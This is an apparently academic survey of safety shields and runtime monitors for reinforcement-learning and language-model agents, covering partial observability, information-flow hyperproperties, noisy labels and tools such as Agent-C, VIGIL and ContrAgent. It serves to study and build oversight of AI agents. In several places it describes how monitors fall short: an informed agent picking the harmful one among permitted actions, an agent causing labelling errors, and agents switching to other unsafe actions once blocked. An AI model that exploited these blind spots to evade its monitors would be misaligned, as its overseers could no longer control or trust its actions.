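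Chatterjee and Doyen (2011), in *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games*, studied games with both chance and an adversary, in which the controller must reach a target. If the controller sees only signals and the adversary sees everything, a deterministic controller may need to remember more than which states are currently possible, but exponential memory is enough. If instead the adversary is the one with limited information, the controller can win from more states, but a deterministic strategy may need memory whose size is a tower of exponentials.

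### Shields built on lists of possible states

A shield can enforce safety rules using only the list of possible states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) builds shields this way and calls the list a belief support. A state estimator updates the list after each action and observation. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still succeed from every list that could result.

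Building the shield requires knowing which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. If the rule is only to avoid certain states, the model may include transitions that never occur. Carr and colleagues mostly used rules that also require the agent to reach a goal with probability 1. For these rules, the model must contain exactly the possible transitions, because if it includes a route to the goal that doesn't exist, the shield could allow actions that make the goal unreachable. The shield keeps the goal reachable but cannot make the agent go there. An agent that keeps trying every allowed action will eventually reach it.

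They tested the shield on six simulated tasks, such as steering a rover with noisy position readings and a limited battery. The models had between 37 and 5,976 states. The largest had almost 2⁵⁹⁷⁶ possible lists, but a SAT-based method computed each shield in under three minutes. The table gives the number of violations for one learning algorithm, averaged over the six tasks. Training lasted 5,000 episodes, with at most one violation in each.

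| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

The zeros follow from the proof, since the models were correct. The last two rows are more informative. Agents trained with a shield still broke the rule after the shield was removed, though far less often if it was removed gradually. Without a shield, giving an agent the list of possible states helped it learn but did not make it safe.

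The shield also made learning easier in some tasks. In a maze with hidden traps, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps on average. With the shield it could not crash, and it reached the exit after about 47 steps. In another task, the agent had to escape from a faster robot that it could see only at close range. A random agent reached the exit in about 1% of episodes without the shield and 8% with it. The agent could also scan the whole grid instead of moving, which ruled out some possible states and made more moves safe. A monitor for the outbox could rule out states in a similar way if it had permission to check whether the outbox was empty.

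Shields are still difficult to compute for larger models. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the environment into regions and computes a smaller shield for each. Each region's model includes the neighbouring states that the agent could enter next, so that one shield can pass the list of possible states to another when the agent crosses a boundary. This method produced shields for environments about a hundred times larger than earlier methods could handle. It works best when the environment divides naturally, for example into separate areas of a map.

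### Late labels and several monitors

Labels can also arrive late. Suppose an authorised person approves something just before the agent reads a record, but the approval reaches the monitor just after the *read*. The three-state automaton moves to *tainted* on the *read* and back to *clean* on the approval, so it would allow a *send* that the rule forbids. If the delay is known, the monitor can reorder the events. It must then treat the current state as hidden, and its list contains every state the environment could have reached since the last label arrived.

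A monitor needs less memory to handle a fixed delay than to handle hidden states in general. It can store the last state it is sure of and the actions it has allowed since. With four possible actions and a delay of three steps, it has to distinguish 64 action sequences for each state. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) develops shields for delayed observations and tests them in a grid world and in the driving simulator Carla, where a car has to avoid collisions using slightly outdated information about other road users.

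The problem becomes much harder if several monitors see different events and cannot share them. For example, one monitor might see only database reads while another sees only the mail tool's sends. The right decision for each can then depend on what the other has seen and how it will respond. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that no algorithm can decide in general whether two such controllers can jointly guarantee a specification in linear temporal logic. If the monitors can exchange their labels before each decision, they act as a single monitor, and the construction with lists of possible states applies again.

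## Agents that see more than the labels

When an agent reads a record, it sees the whole record, but the log contains only the label *read*. The agent may also remember more than the monitor and know facts about its surroundings that no label reflects. If the shield wins with certainty, none of this extra information helps the agent break a rule about labels.

### Why extra information does not defeat a winning shield

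Suppose that every infinite run satisfies the specification as long as the agent takes only actions the shield allows. Then the shield enforces the specification for any agent, including one that reads the full state, tosses coins, keeps an unlimited memory or forecasts the environment's moves perfectly. The agent's session still produces a single run in which it takes only allowed actions, so that run satisfies the specification.

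The proof also covers a label-only monitor that wins the game on lists of possible states, because that monitor wins against every run the arena permits. In the outbox example, an agent that knows exactly when the timer will fire gains no advantage, because the shield never opens a record while a message may be waiting.

The specification must be a set of label sequences, and the labels must be correct. Every action must go through the shield, and the arena must include everything the agent and the environment can do. A gap in the arena is more dangerous with a well-informed agent, because it may have information about a tool that the designer forgot. The shield must also win in every run.

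A similar result holds for the risk budgets described earlier. The shield of Hamel-De le Court and colleagues may read a simplified state that merges many full states, while the agent's policy may depend on the entire history of full states. They prove that every policy the shield accepts stays within the risk limit, provided that any two merged states have the same labels, the same available actions and the same possible probabilities of moving to each simplified state. Under this condition, the details lost in merging don't help predict the next simplified state, so even an agent that uses them cannot make the expected budget grow.

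Such a shield can still reduce the agent's reward. Suppose a harmful action earns reward only when a fair coin lands heads, and the agent can see the coin but the shield cannot. The coin has no effect on safety. With a risk limit of 0.5, an agent that takes the action only on heads complies. But the shield gives the agent a budget of 0.5 whichever way the coin lands, so the agent can take the action with probability at most 0.5. It then earns half the reward it could have earned within the limit, and its total risk is only 0.25. This is why the earlier theorem about the agent's reward requires the simplified history to determine the full one.

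### Rules about details that the labels omit

People often care about details that the labels do not record. Let *P* be a set of acceptable detailed runs, and let *L*(*ρ*) be the label sequence of a run *ρ*. The property *P* is label-determined if any two runs *ρ* and *ρ′* of the arena with *L*(*ρ*) = *L*(*ρ′*) are either both in *P* or both outside it. "No message contains private content" is not label-determined, because after a *read* the agent can send a line from the record or a weather report, and both are labelled *send*.

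A monitor can enforce a stricter property instead:

*P*\* = {*ρ* : every run of the arena with the label sequence *L*(*ρ*) is in *P*}.

*P*\* is the largest label-determined property inside *P*. If *Q* is any label-determined property inside *P* and *ρ* is in *Q*, then every run with the same labels as *ρ* is in *Q* and therefore in *P*, so *ρ* is in *P*\*.

In the example, suppose the agent sends its messages directly, without an outbox. A message sent before the first *read* cannot contain private content, but any later message might. So *P*\* is Schneider's original rule, which forbids all sending after a read. No weaker rule about these labels would prevent every leak.

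If a monitor uses only an action's label to decide whether to block it, it can guarantee *P* only by guaranteeing *P*\*. Two runs with the same labels get the same decisions at every step, so the monitor allows both or neither. A monitor that can also distinguish actions with the same label before they run may be able to guarantee *P* without guaranteeing *P*\*.

If the arena is finite and *P* is omega-regular as a set of move sequences, *P*\* is omega-regular too. Some automaton accepts the runs of the arena outside *P*. Replacing each move on its transitions with the move's label gives a nondeterministic automaton that accepts a label sequence exactly when some violating run has those labels. The complement of an omega-regular set is omega-regular, so the set of label sequences that no violating run can produce is omega-regular. Computing this complement may involve the same exponential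 growth as making a Büchi automaton deterministic.

Labelling can turn a safety property of detailed runs into a liveness requirement on logs. Suppose the rule bans private content in messages, and an auditor sometimes logs *cleared*, which is possible only if no message so far has contained private content. A log with a *send* after a *read* is then acceptable if *cleared* appears later, because that entry shows that the message contained no private content. *P*\* therefore requires that every such *send* is eventually followed by *cleared*. A monitor that cannot control the auditor can meet this requirement only by blocking every *send* after a *read*.

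*P*\* can also be impossible to satisfy. Suppose *P* requires the agent to read a record and then send a report that contains nothing from it. A log with no *send* after a *read* violates *P*, and a log with one could have come from a run that leaked the record. *P*\* is therefore empty, even though an agent can easily satisfy *P*. More memory would not help, but a separate label for messages with private content would, if a labeller can recognise them.

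### Risk estimates that assume an uninformed agent

Suppose a fair coin sets a hidden bit to 0 or 1. The agent then chooses action 0 or action 1, and it does harm if its action equals the bit. The log records both actions as *other*. An agent that reads only labels chooses independently of the bit. If it chooses action 1 with probability *p*, the probability of harm is

½(1 − *p*) + ½*p* = ½.

Every policy that reads only labels therefore does harm with probability one half, but an agent that sees the bit can always do harm or never do it. A designer who computed the risk from all label-based policies would get one half for each, although the true probability could be anything from 0 to 1.

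The condition that Hamel-De le Court and colleagues place on merged states rules this case out. A shield must not merge the states with bit 0 and bit 1, because the same action leads to harm with a different probability in each. A shield that must prevent harm with certainty also prevents harm here, because it would block both actions, either of which might be the harmful one.

When an agent has many options, a shield can estimate that each one is probably safe even if the agent knows which one is harmful. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build a shield that allows an action if its probability of being acceptable, given what the shield has observed, is at least a chosen threshold. In their model, neither the shield nor the agent can see the true state. Suppose an attacker has compromised one of twenty recipients, each equally likely.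 Sending to any particular recipient is safe with probability 95%, so a shield with a 95% threshold allows all twenty. An agent that knows which recipient is compromised can do harm every time, whereas one that doesn't know does harm at most 5% of the time.

If the shield allows *k* actions and each is unsafe with probability at most *r*, the risk at that step is at most *kr*, however much the agent knows. In the example, this bound is 20 × 5% = 100%. The shield could instead pick one recipient in advance and allow only that one. The risk is then at most 5%, because the agent can no longer use its knowledge to choose the recipient.

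Later steps bring a further problem, because an informed agent's actions are evidence about the hidden state. If an agent that always avoids harm chooses action 0, the bit must be 1. A monitor's standard probability update accounts for how an action changes the state but not for why the agent chose it, so the monitor would still assign both bits equal probability.

### Whether the agent passes on what it saw

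Suppose a private record contains a yes or a no. After reading it, the agent books a public meeting at ten or eleven, and the log records only the time. One agent books ten for yes and eleven for no, so anyone who sees the calendar can work out the answer. Another agent chooses the time by tossing a coin, which reveals nothing about the record. If yes and no are equally common, both agents produce the same logs with the same frequencies, so no analysis of the labels can distinguish them, however many sessions it covers.

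Knowing the contents of the record in a single session doesn't answer the question either, because the coin-tossing agent also books ten after a yes half the time. The answer depends on how the agent would have behaved if the record had been different, which is a relation between runs.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009) gave a general definition of such requirements in *Hyperproperties*. They call a set of infinite runs a trace property, which corresponds to a specification here, and model a system as the set of runs it can produce. A hyperproperty is a set of these sets of runs, one for each system that a policy allows. All the information-flow policies they examined were hyperproperties that no trace property could express.

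One of these is generalised noninterference. For any two runs, there must be a third with the secret inputs of the first and the public events of the second. The agent that copies the record fails because it has a run with yes and ten and another with no and eleven, but none with yes and eleven. The coin-tossing agent has all four combinations, so it passes. A stricter policy, observational determinism, requires that any two runs that start out looking the same to the public continue to look the same. It rejects both agents, because the public outcome varies with the record in one and with the coin toss in the other.

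A shield only removes runs. This can break a hyperproperty, although it cannot break a trace property that all of a system's runs satisfy. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. It satisfies a policy that requires only that the set of possible outputs not depend on the secret. If we remove runs until the system always outputs the secret bit, it violates the policy. Likewise, a shield that forbade meetings at eleven after a yes and at ten after a no would turn the coin-tossing agent into the one that leaks. A designer also cannot check such a policy by examining everything the agent might do, because the agent may learn to do only some of those things, and that subset may leak the secret.

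Safety hyperproperties do not have this problem, because a system violates one only if some finite set of its finite runs already shows the violation, and removing runs cannot create such a set. If *k* runs are always enough to show a violation, Clarkson and Schneider call the requirement *k*-safety. They prove that a *k*-safety requirement on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of *k* copies of the system running side by side. Observational determinism needs two copies, so for an arena with 1,000 states, the combined arena has a million.

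Some requirements across sessions are easier than the calendar one. In one of Clarkson and Schneider's examples, a system's runs, taken together, must never output all *k* shares of a secret. A monitor that keeps its memory between sessions can treat them as one long run, and the requirement becomes the earlier rule against opening all the vaults. This does not work for the calendar, because the monitor never sees what the agent would have done with a different record.

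Chalupa, Henzinger and Oliveira da Costa (2025), in *Monitoring Hyperproperties over Observed and Constructed Traces*, explain why observation alone is often not enough. Their example is initial-state opacity, which requires every run to look, to the public, like some run that started in a non-secret state. From observation alone, a monitor can never report a violation, because a matching run may appear in a later session, and it can never confirm compliance, because a later session may have no match.

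They solve this by giving the monitor a generator, a function that constructs runs for comparison. If the generator covers every run that could start in a non-secret state, and none of those runs matches the observed one, the monitor can report a violation with certainty. For the calendar agent, the generator would have to cover everything the agent might do after reading a harmless record. This requires a model of the agent, which the shields in earlier sections did not need.

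Enforcement is harder still. In *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties*, Coenen, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2022) studied rules of the form "for all runs", written in an extension of linear temporal logic. If a fixed number of runs take place in parallel, their enforcer combines them into one and solves a parity game. It leaves the system's outputs alone as long as the combined run stays in the winning region, and takes over before an output would move the run outside it. In the worst case, the computation needed to prepare the enforcer is triply exponential in the number of runs.

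If an unlimited number of sessions can follow one another, no algorithm can decide in general whether a suitable enforcer exists. This setting includes, for example, a fitness tracker that uploads data every day and must not reveal unusual heart rates through differences between days. Coenen and colleagues therefore also describe a weaker enforcer, which corrects only the current session, based on all earlier ones, and does not guarantee that a later session can be correct.

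They tested the version for parallel runs on observational determinism. With one input bit and one output bit, preparing the game took half a second for three runs and 66 seconds for eight. The enforcer then handled eight runs of 10,000 steps each in about half a second. In another test, on a protocol that shares a resource between two processes, preparation took 313 seconds for two runs and did not finish within two hours for more than two.

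Coenen and colleagues also point out that shutting a system down cannot enforce a privacy policy, because an attacker may learn something from the shutdown. The shield for the running example has the same weakness. It blocks a *send* only after a *read*, so someone who doesn't receive an expected routine message can infer that the agent has probably read a private record.

### Predicting the agent from its log

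A shield that wins with certainty needs no model of the agent, but a designer may want a model to estimate risk, detect unusual behaviour or justify blocking fewer actions. Fitting a small automaton to the agent's past logs can fail even if the agent is very simple, because the agent's memory and decisions may depend on details that the labels omit.

If an agent acts on a hidden fact that doesn't affect the labels beforehand, a monitor that sees only the labels can't reliably predict the action, however much memory it has. For example, if the agent copies a hidden bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, any prediction from the labels is wrong half the time.

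In other cases, the labels contain the necessary information, but using it takes a lot of memory. Suppose items arrive in a queue, and the log records each one on arrival as *a* or *b*. The agent sees each item *n* steps later and replies only if it is an *a*. The agent needs no memory because the queue stores the items. To predict its replies, a label reader has to store the last *n* items, which takes 2ⁿ states, or about a million for *n* = 20. The current state fits in only 20 bits, but it would be hard to find the right automaton by fitting small ones to past logs.

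Kozachinskiy gives a small example without a queue. An agent reaches a junction after the labels 0, 0, 1, 1. It goes once round a loop with the labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, returns to the junction, and leaves by another exit. The agent needs one bit of memory to record whether it has visited the junction before. An automaton that reads only labels needs at least three states to distinguish the two visits.

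Two states are not enough because every label comes in blocks of even length, much as with the loops labelled *aa* and *bb* earlier. If 1 sends both states to the same state, the automaton is in that state at both visits. Otherwise each block of 1s leaves the state unchanged, and the automaton is in the same state after two blocks of 0s as after one.

The bounds given earlier show that converting general memory into chromatic memory can increase its size exponentially in the size of the arena. They concern a label-reading strategy that also wins but may behave differently from the original. A predictor has to match what the agent does, so these bounds do not guarantee that a suitable predictor exists.

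### When labels are wrong

So far we have assumed that the labels are incomplete but correct. If a labeller instead makes independent errors with probability 1% per step, the probability of at least one error in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Over an infinite run, an error occurs with probability 1. A guarantee that depends on every label being correct therefore holds, at best, with a probability that shrinks as the session gets longer.

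In the running example, the dangerous errors are a *read* or a *send* logged as *other*, and any event wrongly logged as *approve*. A harmless event logged as *read* only makes the monitor too strict. How long an error matters depends on the rule. After a missed *read*, the monitor's status is wrong only until the next correctly labelled *read* or *approve*. With a limit of 100 tool calls, a missed call leaves the count wrong for the rest of the session.

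A monitor can keep its sure guarantee if the designer knows which errors are possible. It then treats the true label as hidden and tracks every status the rule might have. Suppose the only possible error is that a *read* appears as *other*. After any *other*, the agent may have opened a record, so the monitor must block every *send* until the next *approve*. Any *other* after that approval makes the monitor block sends again, so the agent can do much less than it could with correct labels.

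Scarbro and Mangal use error rates to avoid some of this blocking. They start with a shield that would be correct if it had access to the true state. They then use a sample with known true states to estimate how often each state produces each observation, with a confidence interval for each estimate. The resulting shield tracks a range of probabilities for each state as the system runs, and allows an action only if the original shield would accept it with probability at least *β* in the worst case.

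In their worked example, the probability of state 1 is initially between 0.4 and 0.6. State 1 produces the current observation with probability 0.7 to 0.9, and state 2 with probability 0.2 to 0.4. Bayes' rule then gives state 1 a probability of at least

(0.4 × 0.7)/(0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54

and at most about 0.87. If an action is safe only in state 1, the shield allows it when *β* is 0.5 and blocks it when *β* is 0.6.

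Let *γ* be the lowest probability that an action accepted by the original shield keeps the system safe for one step. Scarbro and Mangal prove that, if the confidence intervals contain the true error rates, the system stays safe for *H* steps with probability at least (*βγ*)ᴴ. The table gives this bound for *γ* = 1, where perception errors are the only source of risk.

| *β* | 20 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
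|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 36% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.999 | 98% | 90% | 37% |

They compared several shields in simulation. One task was to keep an aircraft on a taxiway for 20 steps, using a neural network's estimates of its position. Another was to cross a grid with obstacles, where 50 states produced only three different observations. A run could fail, or get stuck because the shield blocked every action. The next table gives the share of runs with each outcome, using the setting that produced the fewest failures for each shield.

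| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Obstacles: failed | Obstacles: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest observation only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| One estimate of each error rate | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
| Intervals for the error rates | 25.5% | 21.5% | 6% | 80% |

A shield that tracked only the list of possible states blocked almost every taxiing run from the first step, because noisy perception always left too many states possible. It did little better with the obstacles. The shield with intervals failed less often than the one with single estimates, but it still failed in a quarter of taxiing runs. Better observations made more difference than a more elaborate shield. In a third task, balancing a pole on a cart, the observations almost identified the state, and every shield completed at least 97% of runs safely at its best setting.

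A labeller's average error rate also depends on what the agent does. Suppose a labeller is always wrong about one tool and always right about the others. If 1% of the agent's calls go to that tool, the labeller's measured error rate is 1%. If the agent then calls only that tool, the rate rises to 100%, although the labeller has not changed.

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) address this difficulty with conformal prediction. Their perception system outputs a set of states that contains the true one with, say, 95% probability, and their shield allows an action only if it is acceptable for every state in the set. The 95% holds for data like the calibration sample, but a shield changes which situations the agent gets into. They leave open whether the desired safety guarantee can be established for the shielded agent.

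Scarbro and Mangal estimate a separate error rate for each true state, which removes this dependence on how often the agent visits each state. This doesn't help if the agent can influence the errors, for example by choosing a file name that the labeller misreads. The designer then has to assume that the agent chooses which error occurs, and a low average rate no longer limits the risk.

Researchers who train agents with rules over labels have met the same problem. Their rules are often reward machines, finite automata that read labels and issue rewards. In *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) treat uncertain labelling as a special kind of POMDP and focus on predicting the automaton's state directly instead of identifying each label separately. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* also uses probabilities over the automaton's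 states.

Predicting the state directly can matter a lot when errors are related. Suppose a labeller is 90% sure, at each of ten steps, that the agent did not open a private record. If the errors are independent, the probability that it opened none is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If all ten steps involve the same file and the only doubt is whether that file is private, the probability is 90%. In the second case, a monitor that multiplies the ten figures would block sends far more often than it needs to.

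## Label-based monitors on language-model agents

A language-model agent acts on other software through tool calls, which are easier to label than camera images or free text because each call names a tool and lists its arguments. Since late 2025, several teams have built monitors that check the order of an agent's calls as well as each individual call. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks calls as the model generates them. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts, often from third parties. ContrAgent, by Xiao and colleagues, uses rules written as contracts between an agent and its environment.

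### What written policies require

Few written rules need much memory. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) examined the policies for three agent benchmarks: airline customer service, a voice assistant for cars, and an assistant for medical records. They found 126 requirements on the agent's behaviour and judged that ordinary program code could enforce 93 (74%). Only five of the 93 needed temporal logic or information-flow tracking. All five came from the medical policy, which the team generated with language models because that benchmark had none.

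Simple checks were enough for the other 88, and most of them used the arguments of a single call. For example, before an agent cancels a ticket, the code can check that the ticket belongs to the customer. This check needs access to the airline's database but no memory of earlier events. A monitor that receives only the label *cancel* cannot enforce the rule, however much memory it has.

The 33 requirements that code could not enforce concerned tone, unsupported statements, the order of topics in a conversation, and matters of judgement, such as whether a customer has "explicitly" asked for compensation. Many agents have no precise rules. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks and found that 61% stated no rules and another 24% stated only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe".

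### From tool calls to events

In Agent-C, an event consists of the tool's name, its arguments, its output, and selected facts about the state of the tools just before the call, which Agent-C gets from read-only functions supplied by developers. In one rule from its tests, a shop's customer-service agent must have successfully looked up a customer by email before it opens an order, and that customer must own the order. The designer writes the rule in a small language with forms such as "before" and "after", and Agent-C translates it into first-order logic, which can express "for every call of this kind there is an earlier call of that kind".

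Labelling is harder for VIGIL because skills often run shell commands and scripts, which can access the same file in many ways. Its parser turns each call into an action with named arguments, a success or failure status, and a shortened record of the output. A language model then translates the skill's written rules into formulas, using only actions, argument names and values that occur in the run. One of the available formula types forbids an event from a trigger until a release, which fits the running example of no *send* after a *read* until an *approve*.

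ContrAgent evaluates a fixed list of yes-or-no tests at each step, and the answers together form the label. A contract has two formulas over these tests, an assumption about the environment and a guarantee by the agent. For example, a contract might assume that a policy service supplies valid authorisations and guarantee that refunds stay within the authorised limit. If the assumption fails permanently, ContrAgent reports a problem with the environment instead of a violation by the agent.

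### Rules over finite traces

All three systems judge finite traces, which end when the session ends. ContrAgent writes its formulas in linear temporal logic over finite traces, and each formula translates into an ordinary finite automaton that accepts or rejects when the trace ends. Parity conditions are unnecessary because nothing happens infinitely often in a finite trace. For example, the formula "always, eventually an *approve*" requires infinitely many approvals in an infinite sequence, but in a finite trace it requires only that the last event be an *approve*.

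The requirement that an *approve* eventually follow every *read* must therefore be met by the end of the session. Until then, a missing approval is not a violation. ContrAgent blocks a call only if the call would make a violation permanent. When the session ends, ContrAgent reminds the agent of any unmet obligations and records a failure if they remain unmet.

Agent-C turns finite traces into infinite ones by requiring an end event that then repeats forever, much as Alpern and Schneider repeat a program's final state. With finitely many labels, its ordering rules then define omega-regular specifications. But Agent-C cannot make an agent meet its obligations. If the agent stops too early, the session ends in an error state. The proof that sessions comply with the rules covers only sessions that end normally.

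### How far each check looks ahead

Before a call runs, Agent-C combines the rules, the trace so far and the proposed call into one formula. It passes the formula to Z3, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. If Z3 finds a continuation that satisfies all the rules, the call can run. Agent-C is therefore testing whether the trace, extended by the call, is a bad prefix for the rules taken together.

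VIGIL also uses Z3, but it checks each rule separately and only against the trace so far, including the pending call. It blocks calls that break a prohibition or a precondition and checks obligations when the run ends.

For each formula, ContrAgent stores another formula that the rest of the trace must satisfy, a direct counterpart of the residuals in earlier sections. The system updates the stored formula after each event and reports a permanent violation when it simplifies to "false". The computation per update does not grow with the length of the trace. However, some unsatisfiable formulas do not simplify immediately, so the report can come after the first bad prefix, as Xiao and colleagues note.

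These differences matter when two rules interact. Suppose one rule requires an audit entry after every *read*, and another forbids audit entries once someone has sealed the log. A *read* after the log is sealed breaks neither rule yet, but no continuation can satisfy both. Agent-C refuses the *read*. VIGIL allows it and finds the violation at the end. ContrAgent also allows it if the rules are separate contracts, because each can still be satisfied alone. Its pre-deployment conflict check also misses the problem, since the rules are compatible in any session where nobody seals the log.

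| | Agent-C | VIGIL | ContrAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | whole trace | whole trace | one residual formula for each assumption and guarantee, plus counters and stored values |
| Condition for allowing a call | some continuation satisfies all rules together | no prohibition or precondition is broken yet | no contract is known to have failed permanently |
| Model of what the environment can do | none | none | none, apart from the assumptions in contracts |

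None of the three computes a winning region. Agent-C looks for a continuation that may contain any event, including an approval that never comes. In the outbox example, all three would let the agent queue a message and then open a record, because an approval might still arrive before the timer fires. A designer can fix this by solving the game in advance and writing the result as a precondition. In Agent-C, the precondition for a *read* could be an empty outbox, which a state function can check.

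Some other systems do have a model of the agent. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce rules for agents. Among the systems it describes, AgentProof checks the graph of an agent's workflow before deployment, but most agents decide their next steps as they go and have no such graph. ProbGuard learns a probabilistic model from past runs, and in driving tests it warned of violations up to 38.66 seconds ahead. Dantas and colleagues conclude that runtime monitoring is the most mature way to enforce rules, but that its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons.

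### Rules that mention data values

Suppose an agent may send messages only to addresses that someone has approved. Each *approve* and each *send* now carries an address, and the number of possible addresses is unlimited. The residual depends on the set of approved addresses. If *x* was approved in one history but not in another, a message to *x* is acceptable only after the first. Every finite set of addresses therefore has its own residual, so no finite automaton can enforce the rule exactly. The rule is still a safety specification, because a message to an unapproved address violates it immediately.

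With a fixed list of *n* possible addresses, the memory is finite again. There are 2ⁿ residuals, so a maximally permissive shield needs 2ⁿ memory states in the worst case. By the antichain theorem, a controller that only has to avoid violations needs *n* choose ⌊*n*/2⌋ general memory states. For 20 addresses, these counts are 1,048,576 for the shield and 184,756 for the controller. Storing the current state takes one bit per address.

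If each approval replaces the previous one, the monitor has to store only the latest address. For addresses of at most 100 one-byte characters, this takes about 100 bytes. The memory is finite, but the equivalent automaton would have more than 10²⁴⁰ states. A program can compare addresses directly without building that automaton.

ContrAgent can store a value when one event occurs and compare it with an argument of a later call. The automaton receives only the result of the comparison, so its set of labels stays finite. The stored values are still part of the monitor's memory, so that memory is bounded only if the number and length of the values are bounded.

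VIGIL instead lets a rule use the same variable in two events. In its main example, a self-driving system must validate an estimate of the camera's motion before the next step uses it. In the recorded run, the agent validated the final output but never the estimate. The rule has to identify the particular estimate, because validating another file is not enough. Any finished trace contains finitely many values, so the check is finite, but the memory it needs grows with the run.

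Agent-C's rules can also include arithmetic and operations on text, and its check covers all possible future events. Because the rules may multiply whole numbers, no algorithm can decide every check. Kamath and colleagues set a two-minute limit, and Agent-C discards a call unless Z3 confirms that a valid continuation exists. An undecided check can therefore block a harmless call but cannot let a forbidden one through.

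A monitor with limited memory can safely delete an approved address, just as it could stop counting approvals at 1,000, but deleting a prohibition is unsafe. If the rule is never to send to a flagged address, a monitor whose list is full has to replace some entries with broader ones, for example by blocking every address at the same company.

### What happens after a refusal

When Agent-C rejects a call from a model with public weights, it discards the text of that call and has the model generate another. It lacks this control over commercial models, so it resends the whole prompt. After a fixed number of failed attempts, it adds an error message to the model's context. VIGIL denies the call and identifies the events responsible. The surrounding software can then stop the run, ask the user, or restore an earlier checkpoint. ContrAgent can block a call, redirect it to a safe alternative, or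 refer it to a person, and it explains the decision to the agent.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, where a language model plays the customer in 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. A task counted as a success only if the agent completed it without breaking a rule.

| Model and task type | Tasks with a violation, no monitor | Success, no monitor | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
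| Qwen3-32B, retail | 62.3% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 64.7% | 17.3% | 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 7.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 30.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 8.1% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 28.7% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

Agent-C had no violations, as expected, since it refuses every call that would break the encoded rules. The gains in success are more informative, though some may come from runs that, without the monitor, would have finished the task but been counted as failures for breaking a rule.

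Two other safeguards did less well than Agent-C on the retail tasks with Qwen3-32B. AgentSpec, which checks rules when particular actions trigger them, left violations in 15.9% of tasks and succeeded in 37.4%. DynaGuard, which uses a language model as judge, left violations in 22.9% and succeeded in 9.6%. On the airline tasks, AgentSpec succeeded slightly more often than Agent-C, at 38.7%, but left violations in about a fifth of tasks. With Agent-C, an average task with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds, compared with 333 without a monitor.

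In 17 further retail tasks, the simulated customer tried to get the agent to do something forbidden. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the forbidden action in 29.4% of them without a monitor and in none with Agent-C.

Xiao and colleagues tested ContrAgent on SOPBench, which covers seven customer-service domains, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. The second column below gives success on tasks the rules permit, and the third gives the share of forbidden tasks that did not go through.

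| Safeguard | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks stopped | Extra time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 32% | none |
| Rules in the prompt | 64% | 94% | 0.905 s |
| Language model judging each call | 24% | 98% | 1.34 s |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% | 0.135 s |

With a weaker Gemini model, rules in the prompt stopped only 45% of forbidden tasks, while ContrAgent still stopped 98%. The share of permitted tasks completed under ContrAgent fell to 68%, because a monitor cannot make an agent more capable. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and their software derives from that company's product.

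Hong and colleagues also found that success rates rose with their simpler checks, from 59% to 72% for the car assistant and from 59% to 67% for medical records. The gains on the airline tasks were not statistically significant. Without the checks, 20% to 78% of tasks contained a violation that code could have prevented, depending on the model and benchmark. The team suggests that error messages help because the agent learns why a call failed and can try something else.

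Results were much worse in a τ-bench study that Dantas and colleagues discuss. Blocking up to 94% of unsafe actions left fewer than 5% of tasks both safe and correct in most settings, because agents turned to other unsafe actions. Dantas and colleagues say Agent-C did better because it generates an acceptable call to replace the rejected one. That explanation is plausible, but the evidence for and against it is weak, and Dantas and colleagues give seven of the field's nine main empirical claims the lowest grade of certainty. All these task-success figures also come from models released in 2025 or earlier, and current models may respond differently to a refusal.

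### Measured labelling errors

The tests of VIGIL measured how well it detects violations in recorded runs, not whether agents complete their tasks. Li and colleagues labelled 152 runs by hand, and 72 of them contained a violation.

| System | Violations found, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Language model judging the whole trace | 48 | 5 |
| Progent (permissions for single calls) | 40 | 47 |
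| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

These figures probably overstate how well VIGIL would detect violations in general, because the team excluded runs whose traces lacked the evidence to judge them. False alarms would also make up a larger share of alerts if violations were rarer. If one run in 100 contained a violation, 1,000 runs would produce about 10 correct alerts and 99 false ones at the measured rates.

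In a separate study of 216 runs with published skills, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the team confirmed 34. One of these led the team to a defect in NVIDIA's skills, which set no limit on how often an agent could resubmit a failed job to expensive processors. NVIDIA acknowledged the problem.

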